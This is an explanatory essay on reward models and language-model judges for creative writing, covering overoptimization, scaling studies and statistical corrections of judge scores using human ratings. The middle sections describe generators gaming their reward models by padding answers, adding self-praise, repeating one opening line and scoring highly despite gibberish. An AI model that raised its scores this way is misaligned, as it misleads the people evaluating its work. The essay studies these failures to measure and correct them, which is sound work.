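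If scores and quality are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and are jointly normal (both bell-shaped, with a linear relation) with a correlation of r, a text with a score of s has an expected quality of r × s. The highest of 64 independent scores is on average 2.34, so the highest-scoring text has an expected quality of 2.34 × r, which is 1.88 for r = .8 and .70 for r = .3. A text 1.88 standard deviations above average is better than 97% of texts, and one .70 above average is better than 76%, so even a weak reward model can be worth using to select text.

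*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) covers a similar case where the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest-scoring text in a batch is then worse than its score suggests, but choosing from a larger batch still gives a better text. If larger batches give worse texts on average, the score's errors must take some other form.

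Rare, extreme errors can produce such a fall. Suppose r is .8 for ordinary texts, but one text in 1,000 contains something the model greatly overrates. These texts have a quality of −3 but score higher than every ordinary text.

| Number of texts to choose from | Expected top score, ordinary texts | Quality of the winner, r = .3 | Quality of the winner, r = .8 | Quality of the winner, r = .8 with rare extreme errors |
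|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | .31 | .82 | .81 |
| 16 | 1.77 | .53 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 64 | 2.34 | .70 | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| 256 | 2.83 | .85 | 2.26 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | .97 | 2.59 | −.94 |

A batch of 64 has a 6% chance of containing at least one of the overrated texts, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A developer would probably not notice the problem in advance, because a test set of 200 texts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Even in a very large test set, the overrated texts would lower the correlation only from .80 to about .77 if their scores were 5 standard deviations above the average.

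### Why training is harsher than selection

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among texts the generator would have written anyway. If a mannerism occurs in one story in 10,000, it can occur in at most 64 in 10,000 of the stories that best-of-64 sampling selects, however highly the reward model scores it.

Training has no such limit. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several texts, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the generator to make texts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Each round starts from the generator as adjusted in the last, so after hundreds of rounds the mannerism could appear in nearly every story.

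The correlation between score and quality (r) can also fall as the texts change. The generator's stories may become less like the texts the reward model was trained on, perhaps stories by Reddit users. The stories may also become equally good in the respects the model measures well, so that the remaining differences in score come from the respects it measures badly. If r falls from .8 to .3, choosing the best of 64 stories improves quality by .70 standard deviations instead of 1.88. If r becomes negative, choosing higher-scoring stories lowers quality.

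Overoptimization means pushing text towards a higher predicted score until its real quality stops improving or gets worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Measuring overoptimization without human raters

Observing overoptimization directly requires collecting human ratings at every stage of training, which is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model, the "gold model", and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used the proxies to select answers or to train a generator, and scored the results with the gold model.

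The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The researchers described the gold score R with two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of texts has moved from that of the original generator. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they diminish. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with values up to 60,000.

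Larger proxy models and more training data both led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Subtracting a penalty from the reward as the generator moves away from its starting point, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not produce a higher gold score at any given KL divergence.

Overoptimization occurred in this experiment even though the labels contained no noise, since the gold model's labels always favored the answer with the higher gold score. The experiment doesn't show when overoptimization would begin with human raters, whose preferences are noisier and may be harder for a proxy to learn than a language model's.

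Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain in quality was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

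This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by 41%. It also implies that K should grow only about as fast as log M, because moving the generator further doesn't help and risks overoptimization.

The square root and the diminishing returns in the table above both arise because the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). Aouad and colleagues derive their formula by treating the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw, so comparing two answers provides no information about a third. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, so the formula's close fit is somewhat surprising.

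Developers can also train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this approach also leads to overoptimization, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Adding a correction for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse. In his course on training with human feedback, Lambert says the same pattern recurs in practice, with the training reward continuing to rise while other evaluations peak and then decline.

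### Training story generators on Reddit preferences

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied a similar design to creative writing. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model, the reference model, on 21,000 of LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

The reference model then chose the better story in about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained two kinds of smaller judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on its choices. Answer-only judges learned to give a verdict immediately, through ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

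Finally, the researchers used the judges to train story generators. For each prompt, the generator wrote two stories, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the researchers discarded the pair. Otherwise they adjusted the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score of a text y with

s(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

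where π(y) is the probability of the text under the generator and π₀(y) its probability under the starting model. Lowering the loss makes the preferred story more probable relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how closely the generator stays tied to the starting model, and it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas.

Every ten training steps, the researchers saved a set of the generator's stories. The reference model compared stories from different stages and different generators, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings.

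The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size, as measured by agreement with the reference model on held-out pairs of human stories. But the answer-only judges produced generators with higher peak ratings in seven of eight settings:

| Generator (billions of parameters) | Judge (billions of parameters) | Lead with the answer-only judge, in Elo points | 95% interval |
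|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points means that the reference model would prefer the story from the generator with the answer-only judge about 67% of the time. The results show only one run per setting, and the intervals reflect only uncertainty about the comparisons, not any variation between training runs.

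One run with a reasoning judge clearly shows overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the generator's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference model fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the judge would prefer the later stories to the earlier ones about 72% of the time, but the reference model would do so only about 15% of the time. Across the eight settings, generators with reasoning judges ended an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for those with answer-only judges.

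Training a judge further did not always improve the generator either. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better generator than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so these results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful. Raychev and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a judge may learn reasoning that leads to the right verdict on human stories but is unreliable on the generator's.

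No people rated the generators' stories, and the reference model's verdicts may become less reliable as those stories change, because it was trained on human-written ones. It was also an answer-only model of the same family as the judges, so the answer-only judges may have shared more of its biases than the other judges did.

The researchers checked 80 pairs of stories with a different, larger judge from the same family. It chose the story from the generator with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. They call this result inconclusive, but it casts doubt on the size of the original lead. The pairs came from the settings with leads of 135 and 269 points, which imply about 60 wins out of 80 for the answer-only side. That estimate is approximate, but most of the lead seems to depend on which model judges the stories.

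Other results are more encouraging for trained judges. Training with larger answer-only judges produced better generators, even when the judge was much larger than the generator. A 4-billion-parameter generator reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a judge of the same size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Reasoning judges also improved with size, though the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

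Training the judge also helped. In a separate set of ratings, the generator's rating peaked at 961 with a trained answer-only judge and 476 with an untrained one. With reasoning judges, the peaks were 803 and 542, although by step 460 the trained judge's generator had fallen slightly behind the untrained judge's. The trained judges had learned to imitate the reference model that produced these ratings, so some advantage is unsurprising.

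### Long answers and self-praise

The Elo ratings don't show how a generator has learned to raise its score. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, measured two such habits, mainly in Chinese writing. They trained two generators from the same base model, each with its own reward model. The first reward model was a Bradley–Terry model, trained on about 200,000 preferences, that gave each answer a single score. The second was a language model, trained on about 10,000 selected pairs, that wrote criteria and a critique before scoring two answers side by side. They called the generator trained with the second reward model Writing-Zero.

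The generator trained with single scores wrote answers with a mean length of 1,872, 45% longer than Writing-Zero's mean of 1,292. It also tended to add passages explaining how well its answer met the user's request. These passages had a mean length of 417, or 22% of the average answer, compared with 58, or 4%, in Writing-Zero's answers.

Some of the first generator's answers also degenerated into gibberish. Yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. Another of Jia and colleagues' reward models, trained on human preferences for their own test prompts, rated Writing-Zero higher (3.84 against 2.83). A developer who relied only on WritingBench would have chosen the worse generator.

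As in Raychev and colleagues' study, the reward model that was more accurate on held-out pairs gave the worse result. On two sets of writing preferences, the single-score model was right 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, while the model that wrote critiques was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time. But the two generators were also trained with different reinforcement learning methods, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the reward models.

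Human evaluation only weakly supports the advantage of critiques. Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with a starting model that they had already fine-tuned for writing. On 166 prompts, people judged the answers of the generator trained with critiques better in 28 cases, worse in 18 and equally good in 120. That difference could easily be due to chance. The same generator beat its starting model by a wider margin, 47 to 13 with 106 ties.

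### When a better judge gives a better generator

*Rewarding Creativity* provides stronger evidence from human readers. Its judge, which also analysed two stories before choosing one, agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size agreed with them on 54.1%. People then compared stories by the trained generator with stories by others on 300 new prompts:

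| Compared with | Trained generator preferred | Tie | Other generator preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its starting model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A generator trained with the Bradley–Terry model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Here the judge that was more accurate on fixed pairs also produced the better generator. A further comparison kept the training method the same and changed only the judge used as the reward model. People preferred the stories from the generator trained with the more accurate judge 62.7% of the time. The result also shows that a judge can be wrong about almost a third of pairs and still be useful for training. Errors that vary from story to story partly cancel out over many updates, as they do in an average, but consistent biases remain.

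Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, also found that a reward model's accuracy on fixed texts predicted its success in training a generator. They defined quality as meeting the requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit or a particular closing sentence. To create texts of known rank, they had a language model answer the full prompt and then versions with more and more requirements removed. They tested whether reward models could recover this order, and used three of the models to train a generator.

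Of three reward models, the one with the highest rank correlation (94.6 out of 100) produced the best generator on two writing benchmarks, the second (85.4) produced the second best, and the third (82.5) produced the worst. Ren and colleagues call their test "highly predictive", but three reward models would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The generator that wrote gibberish had also scored highly on one of the two benchmarks, WritingBench. The result is still plausible, because a required closing sentence is harder to fake than an impression of creativity.

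The studies don't settle whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict. In *Writing-Zero* and *Rewarding Creativity*, judges that wrote critiques were associated with better generators, but both papers compared them with models that gave single scores. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned with judges that answered immediately, and both kinds read two stories together. A developer choosing between judges would have to train a generator with each and have people read the generators' output.

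### Loss of variety

A generator can also raise its score by writing much the same story every time. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generator with an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories the generator wrote at its peak had the same opening line. The reference model rated this generator above the one trained with a reasoning judge, although the second generator's stories repeated fewer lines.

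The ratings could not penalize this repetition because the reference model compared one story from each generator at a time. The training reward does not penalize it either, because a generator can maximize its average score by writing the highest-scoring story every time.

DPO limits this through β, but a small β allows even slight preferences to have a large effect. Suppose a judge prefers story A to story B 52.5% of the time, which is almost a coin toss. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a difference in s of 0.1. With Raychev and colleagues' usual β of 0.02, a generator that fitted this preference exactly would have

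log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) = 0.1 / 0.02 = 5

The probability of A relative to B would then be e⁵, or about 148, times what it was before training. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it moves toward it. A larger β would keep more of the original variety, but in their experiments it also led to lower ratings. The smallest value they tried, 0.002, gave the highest rating.

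General-purpose models can also give very similar answers. In examples from *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o all completed the sentence "At a sleepover we ..." by writing about building a fort out of pillows or blankets.

### Rewarding novelty and diversity

Ismayilzada and colleagues tried to counter this loss of variety by changing how much each training example counts. They built a collection of more than 200,000 human answers to creativity tests, with ratings, and took 42,058 pairs from its English part. They then multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by a weight based on the preferred answer:

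weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

Diversity is the answer's average semantic distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty measures how unusual the distances between the words in the answer are, compared with those in the other preferred answers. Surprise is the answer's perplexity under another language model, and quality is its score from an existing reward model. All four are scaled to between 0 and 1, and the λ values determine which of them are used.

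Suppose the developer uses only diversity and novelty, with both λ values set to 1. A pair whose preferred answer has a diversity of .9 and a novelty of .7 gets a weight of 1.6, four times the weight of a pair whose preferred answer has .2 on both. Human ratings still determine which answer in a pair is better, so an answer gains nothing from being strange unless raters preferred it.

The method also avoids one cause of overoptimization. It weights answers that people have already written, and no model scores the generator's own answers during training, so the generator can't gradually find texts that a reward model overrates. It can still learn too much from the features that the four measures favour.

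The trained models scored higher on novelty, diversity and surprise than the same models with ordinary DPO. This is weak evidence, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same measures. A better test is NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to the same prompt and counts how many are really different. These models did better on it than every model they were compared with, including GPT-4o. Their answers were slightly lower in quality than those of a model fine-tuned only on highly rated human answers.

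People also preferred the new models' answers. In a blind test, 15 people compared pairs of sentence completions and chose the more creative one. They were told not to reward length. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, including ordinary DPO and GPT-4o. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse.

The test was small, with 320 comparisons across 20 pairings of models, or about 16 each. It used only four prompts, all from the sentence completion task, and the raters agreed moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of .463, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also used only each model's four best answers out of 16, ranked by the sum of the four automatic measures, and people might have reacted differently to typical answers.

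Raters who see one answer from each model can't judge variety either, so the human test supports the claim about creativity but not the one about diversity. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts. The training data included tests of malevolent creativity, in which people think of ways to take revenge on someone or sabotage them, and raters had given the more inventive plans higher scores.

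## Checking and correcting a scoring model

A researcher with 10,000 new texts can't rely on a scoring model's published correlation, but can have people rate a few hundred of the texts and use those ratings to measure the model's errors and correct its average scores.

### Rating a random sample

Suppose half of the 10,000 texts are students' answers to the alternate uses task, the other half are a chatbot's, and a researcher wants to know which are more original. The researcher first draws 100 answers at random from each group. Checking only the highest-scoring answers would exaggerate how much the model overrates the answers overall, because an unusually high score is more likely to be too high. A study that also compares languages or age groups needs a random sample from each of those.

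The researcher then removes anything that reveals the source, such as a chatbot's bullet points, and gives the shuffled answers to several raters. Each rater should score answers from both groups, so that a strict rater lowers both averages equally. It also helps to check that none of the answers were in the model's training data, since duplicates inflated agreement in the image-captioning audit.

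If the raters disagree with each other, the model can't agree with all of them. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, had three people label each text in a sample and kept only tasks where their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was at least .4. It then tested whether a prompted judge could replace a human annotator, and found that this depended on the model.

Three results are worth reporting: the correlation within each prompt, the average error in each group, and the spread of both the scores and the ratings. The spread matters because, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prompted judges tend to avoid extreme categories. In a creative writing example from *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the judge gave only 3 of the 150 texts in the creative group the two high ratings needed to count as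 creative.

A method can also have the lowest average error without having the highest correlation with human ratings. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Assessing Creativity in Student Programming Artifacts*, GPT-4o rated 383 music programs by students, using three kinds of prompt. A prompt with scored examples gave the lowest average error, .58 points, but a prompt without examples gave the highest correlation with experts' ratings.

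### A high correlation with the wrong group ahead

Suppose the model gives the students' answers an average score of 3.0 and the chatbot's 3.4, while people would give them average ratings of 2.9 and 2.7. The model therefore scores the wrong group higher. Suppose also that, across all the answers, the standard deviation is 0.9 for the ratings and 0.6 for the scores, and that scores and ratings correlate at .71 within each group.

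The correlation across both groups together is still .63. If the correlation within each group were .90, the overall correlation would be .81, as high as Ocsai's in its original study, and the model would still rank the wrong group higher. The error has little effect on the correlation because answers differ much more within each group than the groups differ from each other. The problem is clear from the average error in each group, since the model overrates the students' answers by 0.1 and the chatbot's by 0.7.

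### Prediction-powered inference

The rated sample can also correct the model's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the formula

corrected mean = model's mean over all texts + average of (human rating − model score) over the rated texts

Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

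In the example, the model's scores average 3.2 over all 10,000 answers. On the 200 rated answers, people's ratings average 0.4 lower than the model's scores, so the corrected mean is 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8.

Averaging the 200 human ratings without using the model could give too low a score, because the sample may happen to contain slightly weak answers. Suppose people give the sample an average of 2.75 and the model gives it 3.15. The model's average for the whole collection is 3.20, so the sample seems to be 0.05 worse than the collection as a whole. The formula adds that 0.05 to the raters' 2.75, which again gives 2.80.

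The corrected mean has a standard error of

√(SD of differences² / n + SD of scores² / N)

where n is the number of rated texts and N the number of all texts. With standard deviations of 0.7 for the differences and 0.6 for the scores, this is √(0.49/200 + 0.36/10,000), or about 0.050. The 200 ratings alone have a standard error of 0.9/√200 = 0.064, and it would take about 326 of them to match the corrected mean. The model's uncorrected average has a standard error of only 0.006, so it looks extremely precise while being 0.4 too high.

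The correction backfires if the model is poor. When the differences vary more than the ratings, the corrected mean is less precise than the ratings alone. If scores and ratings have the same spread, this happens at any correlation below .5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the model a weight λ:

corrected mean = mean rating in the sample + λ × (model's mean over all texts − model's mean over the sample)

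A λ of 1 gives the original formula, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. The best value is estimated from the data, and in the example it is about 0.93. With the best λ and a very large number of unrated texts, n ratings are worth about n/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between scores and ratings:

| Correlation of scores with ratings | What 200 ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| .20 | 208 |
| .50 | 267 |
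| .63 | 332 |
| .80 | 556 |
| .90 | 1,053 |

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the model works, but in its basic form the rated texts must be a random sample and the model must not have learned from their ratings. If the researcher fine-tunes the model on the same 200 ratings, its errors on them will be smaller than on the other texts, and the correction will be too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same ratings for training and correction by dividing them into parts, training a model on all but one part, measuring its errors on the remaining part, and repeating this for each part. They found that this gives more precise results than setting aside some of the ratings for training.

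The correction applies to averages and doesn't make the score of any single text more accurate. It also doesn't remove any bias that the raters share.

### A separate correction for each group

One correction for all texts cannot fix a comparison, because it moves both groups by the same amount:

| | Students | Chatbot | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| After one shared correction of −0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
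| After separate corrections of −0.1 and −0.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

Separate corrections are less precise because each uses only 100 ratings. Within each group, the differences between ratings and scores have a standard deviation of about 0.63, so the chatbot's lead of −0.2 has a standard error of 0.09 and a 95% interval from −0.38 to −0.02. The researcher would need about 700 rated answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1.

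*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction for yes-or-no verdicts can remain valid for a new set of texts, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is actually right, and not on who wrote it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where the judge's error rates depended on which model wrote the answer. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a prompted judge, Mistral Large, marked each answer right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

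That correction made the error worse because it divides the raw difference by

J = share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was about .38 for Qwen's answers and .09 for Gemma's, and −12.7 divided by .38 is about −33. Separate prediction-powered corrections put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the 95% interval (6 to 24) still missed the true value.

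This is a hard case because the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. It also uses exam questions with known answers, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about creativity ratings. But two maths results were less extreme and still misleading, because both judges' raw verdicts put Gemma significantly behind even though the models were almost equally accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's accuracy for each group and making a weaker claim when that accuracy clearly differs between groups.

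### Controlling for length

A researcher who suspects that the chatbot's answers score higher because they are longer can try to remove the effect of length without any human ratings. The usual method is to fit a regression that predicts the score from a text's source and length, then compare the sources as if all their texts were equally long. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) applies this method to prompted judges.

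Correcting for the length of answers can make a score much harder to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies this correction to a benchmark in which a judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a reference model. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%.

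But the regression removes everything correlated with length, including real merit. Suppose each extra word raises the model's score by 0.02 and the chatbot's answers are 20 words longer. The correction then lowers their average score by 0.4. If human ratings also rise by 0.01 per word, because the detail makes an idea cleverer, the correction should have removed only 0.2.

With a rated sample, the researcher can instead test whether the *difference* between human ratings and model scores depends on length. In this example, the difference falls by 0.01 per word, so the correction removes only 0.2. If the difference doesn't change with length, no correction is needed, even if the scores themselves depend strongly on length. This method works poorly if nearly all the chatbot's answers are longer than the students', because few answers of similar length can be compared.

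An experiment can test whether a judge rewards detail or only length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives prompted judges two kinds of pairs: an answer and the same answer with filler added, and a complete answer and a shortened version. A judge that rewards only length would prefer the longer text in both. Three of the judges tended to prefer the padded answers, while a Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded ones. All four chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that preferred padding could recognize missing content.

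Scoring models can also be biased against long texts. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that metrics which rate translations without a reference tend to give longer translations lower scores. A researcher who assumed the usual bias toward long texts and lowered their scores to correct for it would make this error worse.

### Learning from a few local ratings

The ratings can also improve the scores of single texts. The simplest way is to fit a straight line, rating = a + b × score, which corrects the level and spread of the scores but leaves their order within a group unchanged. Only a and b have to be estimated, so 200 ratings are plenty. Changing the order requires more than fitting a line, such as retraining the model. COMET improved on biomedical text after training on 1,000 judgements of such text, but it had already been trained on many thousands of other judgements.

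Starting from scratch with a few dozen ratings is much less promising. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model on human ratings for several tasks. For product descriptions, where the model had 57 training examples, its Kendall's tau on new texts was only .05. But with batches of 16 and three passes through the data, it received only about 12 updates, compared with about 74,000 for the RoBERTa metaphor model, so longer training might have done somewhat better.

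AutoMetrics itself uses the ratings differently. A language model reads the task and some rated examples and writes 17 possible measures, mostly criteria and scoring guides for a prompted judge. The system can add existing metrics from a collection of 48. It then weights each measure by how closely it follows the human ratings, keeps the best five and combines them into one score. In tests on three datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings.

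With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, AutoMetrics had the highest tau on all five main tasks. On product descriptions its tau was .38, against .27 for an ordinary prompted judge. A tau of .38 means that about 69% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. On the other four tasks, its lead over the next best method was .02 or less. With GPT-4o mini, AutoMetrics failed on travel plans, with a tau of −.03 against .20 for the ordinary judge.

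These results are good evidence that 80 ratings can be enough to choose and weight criteria. They don't show that the method works for creativity, which was not among the tasks, or that its average scores are right for each group. A small sample can also favour a criterion by chance. In a further test with an airline assistant, the system discarded two of the five selected criteria because they had negative weights, although it had designed them to measure quality.

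### Combining raters and models

More raters per answer make each rating more reliable but leave less money for rating other answers. Suppose the researcher can afford 400 judgements, and the 0.7 used above is the standard deviation when two people rate each answer. If a single rating has a noise variance of 0.4, two ratings each for 200 answers give the corrected mean a standard error of 0.050, while one rating each for 400 answers gives 0.042. Rating more answers once therefore measures the average error more precisely, though a smaller subset should be rated twice to estimate reliability. The work should still be split among several raters, because if one person rates everything, their strictness remains in the result however many answers they read.

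Averaging several models helps less than averaging several people if the models make the same mistakes. In *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research*, Claude and ChatGPT agreed with each other on the creativity of stories (an ICC of .67) more than their ratings agreed with the human average (.50), though the second figure is uncertain, with an interval from .18 to .73. If n models each correlate at r with people and at c with each other, and their scores have the same spread, their average correlates with people at

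r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

For r = .50 and c = .67, two models reach .55 and ten reach .60. No number of such models could exceed .61.

### Keeping the same version

Scores from different versions of a model are not interchangeable. If the researcher scores the students' answers in March and the chatbot's in June, and the provider updates the model in between, the update alone could create a difference between the two groups' scores. The researcher should therefore score both groups with the same model version, prompt and settings, and name them in the report. Tutone and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 as their judge partly because its weights are public, so other researchers can run the same model later.

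A better model may not score better in an existing setup. Ryan and colleagues found that measures developed with one language model performed worse with another. After any change, the researcher can score the 200 rated answers again and recalculate the corrections for each group, without paying for new ratings.

### When a prompted judge does as well

A prompted judge needs no training data, but its agreement with people varies widely. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), an automatic language-model rater correlated at .88 with experts on held-out creative work. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, the correlation for creative writing was .16. *Using Poly-Encoders for Computationally Efficient Automated Creativity Assessment* (2026) cites correlations from .20 to .67 for early GPT-4 judges and adds that such systems have trouble with absolute scores.

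*Automated Scoring of Creative Achievement* (2026) offers some of the best evidence for replacing human raters. People in two datasets described their three most significant creative achievements. Human judges rated the descriptions, and so did GPT-4o and two Llama models, which were given no examples. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at .53 to .80 and were largely as strongly related to outside criteria as the human ratings were.

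That supports using prompted judges in research that relates creative achievement to other traits. It doesn't show that the judges would treat two groups of people alike, or that they do better than a fine-tuned model, since the study compared them only with people. Achievements may also be easier to rate than ideas, because a description can mention a prize or a publication. The models were less reliable at sorting achievements into nine fields, such as music and visual arts, with 62.3% accuracy.

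For the alternate uses task, a September 2026 study gives a more detailed comparison. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, had Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, rate 139 answers that two people had already rated. The table gives Spearman correlations:

| | Judge with each rater | Judge with the raters' average | Raters with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | .55 and .60 | .64 | .67 |
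| Usefulness | .51 and .60 | .60 | .75 |
| Surprise | .50 and .57 | .57 | .84 |

For originality, the judge's agreement with one rater at a time is about 86% of the agreement between the two raters. Moon and colleagues calculate 95% because they compare the judge with the average of the two raters, which contains less noise than one person's ratings. They describe the agreement between the raters as a ceiling, but the true ceiling for agreement with the average is higher, at about .90. The judge is therefore a useful but weaker substitute for one more rater of originality, and clearly worse than a person at rating surprise.

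Moon and colleagues then used this judge to score answers by another model, Gemma 4, which were not among the 139. They did not measure the judge's average error on these answers, so the kind of group bias described above could have affected the comparison. They call the scores "noisy ordinal indicators" and also use other measures.

The same judge did much worse on a different task. Moon and colleagues compared its quality ratings of 750 chatbot answers with the averages of about 25 people per answer. The Pearson correlation was .28, and the judge scored answers 0.69 points too high on average on a five-point scale. Almost all the answers had fairly high human ratings, which lowers the correlation, but the averages from two halves of the raters still correlated at .62. The judge was within one point of the rounded human average 84% of the time, so it would have looked accurate by that measure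 alone.

GPT-4o, the Llama models and the GPT-4 model that Ocsai outperformed on German answers are now old, and Qwen3.6-27B is small compared with the leading models, so the best current judges may agree with people more closely. A researcher can check this for a particular collection by running a fine-tuned model and a current prompted judge on the same rated sample. With 200 ratings, a correlation of .60 has a 95% interval from about .50 to .68, so a small gap between the two is a poor reason to choose one over the other. Separate corrections remove either model's average error. A correlation of .70 within the groups would then make an estimate from 200 ratings as precise as one from about 390 ratings without a model, compared with about 310 for a correlation of .60.
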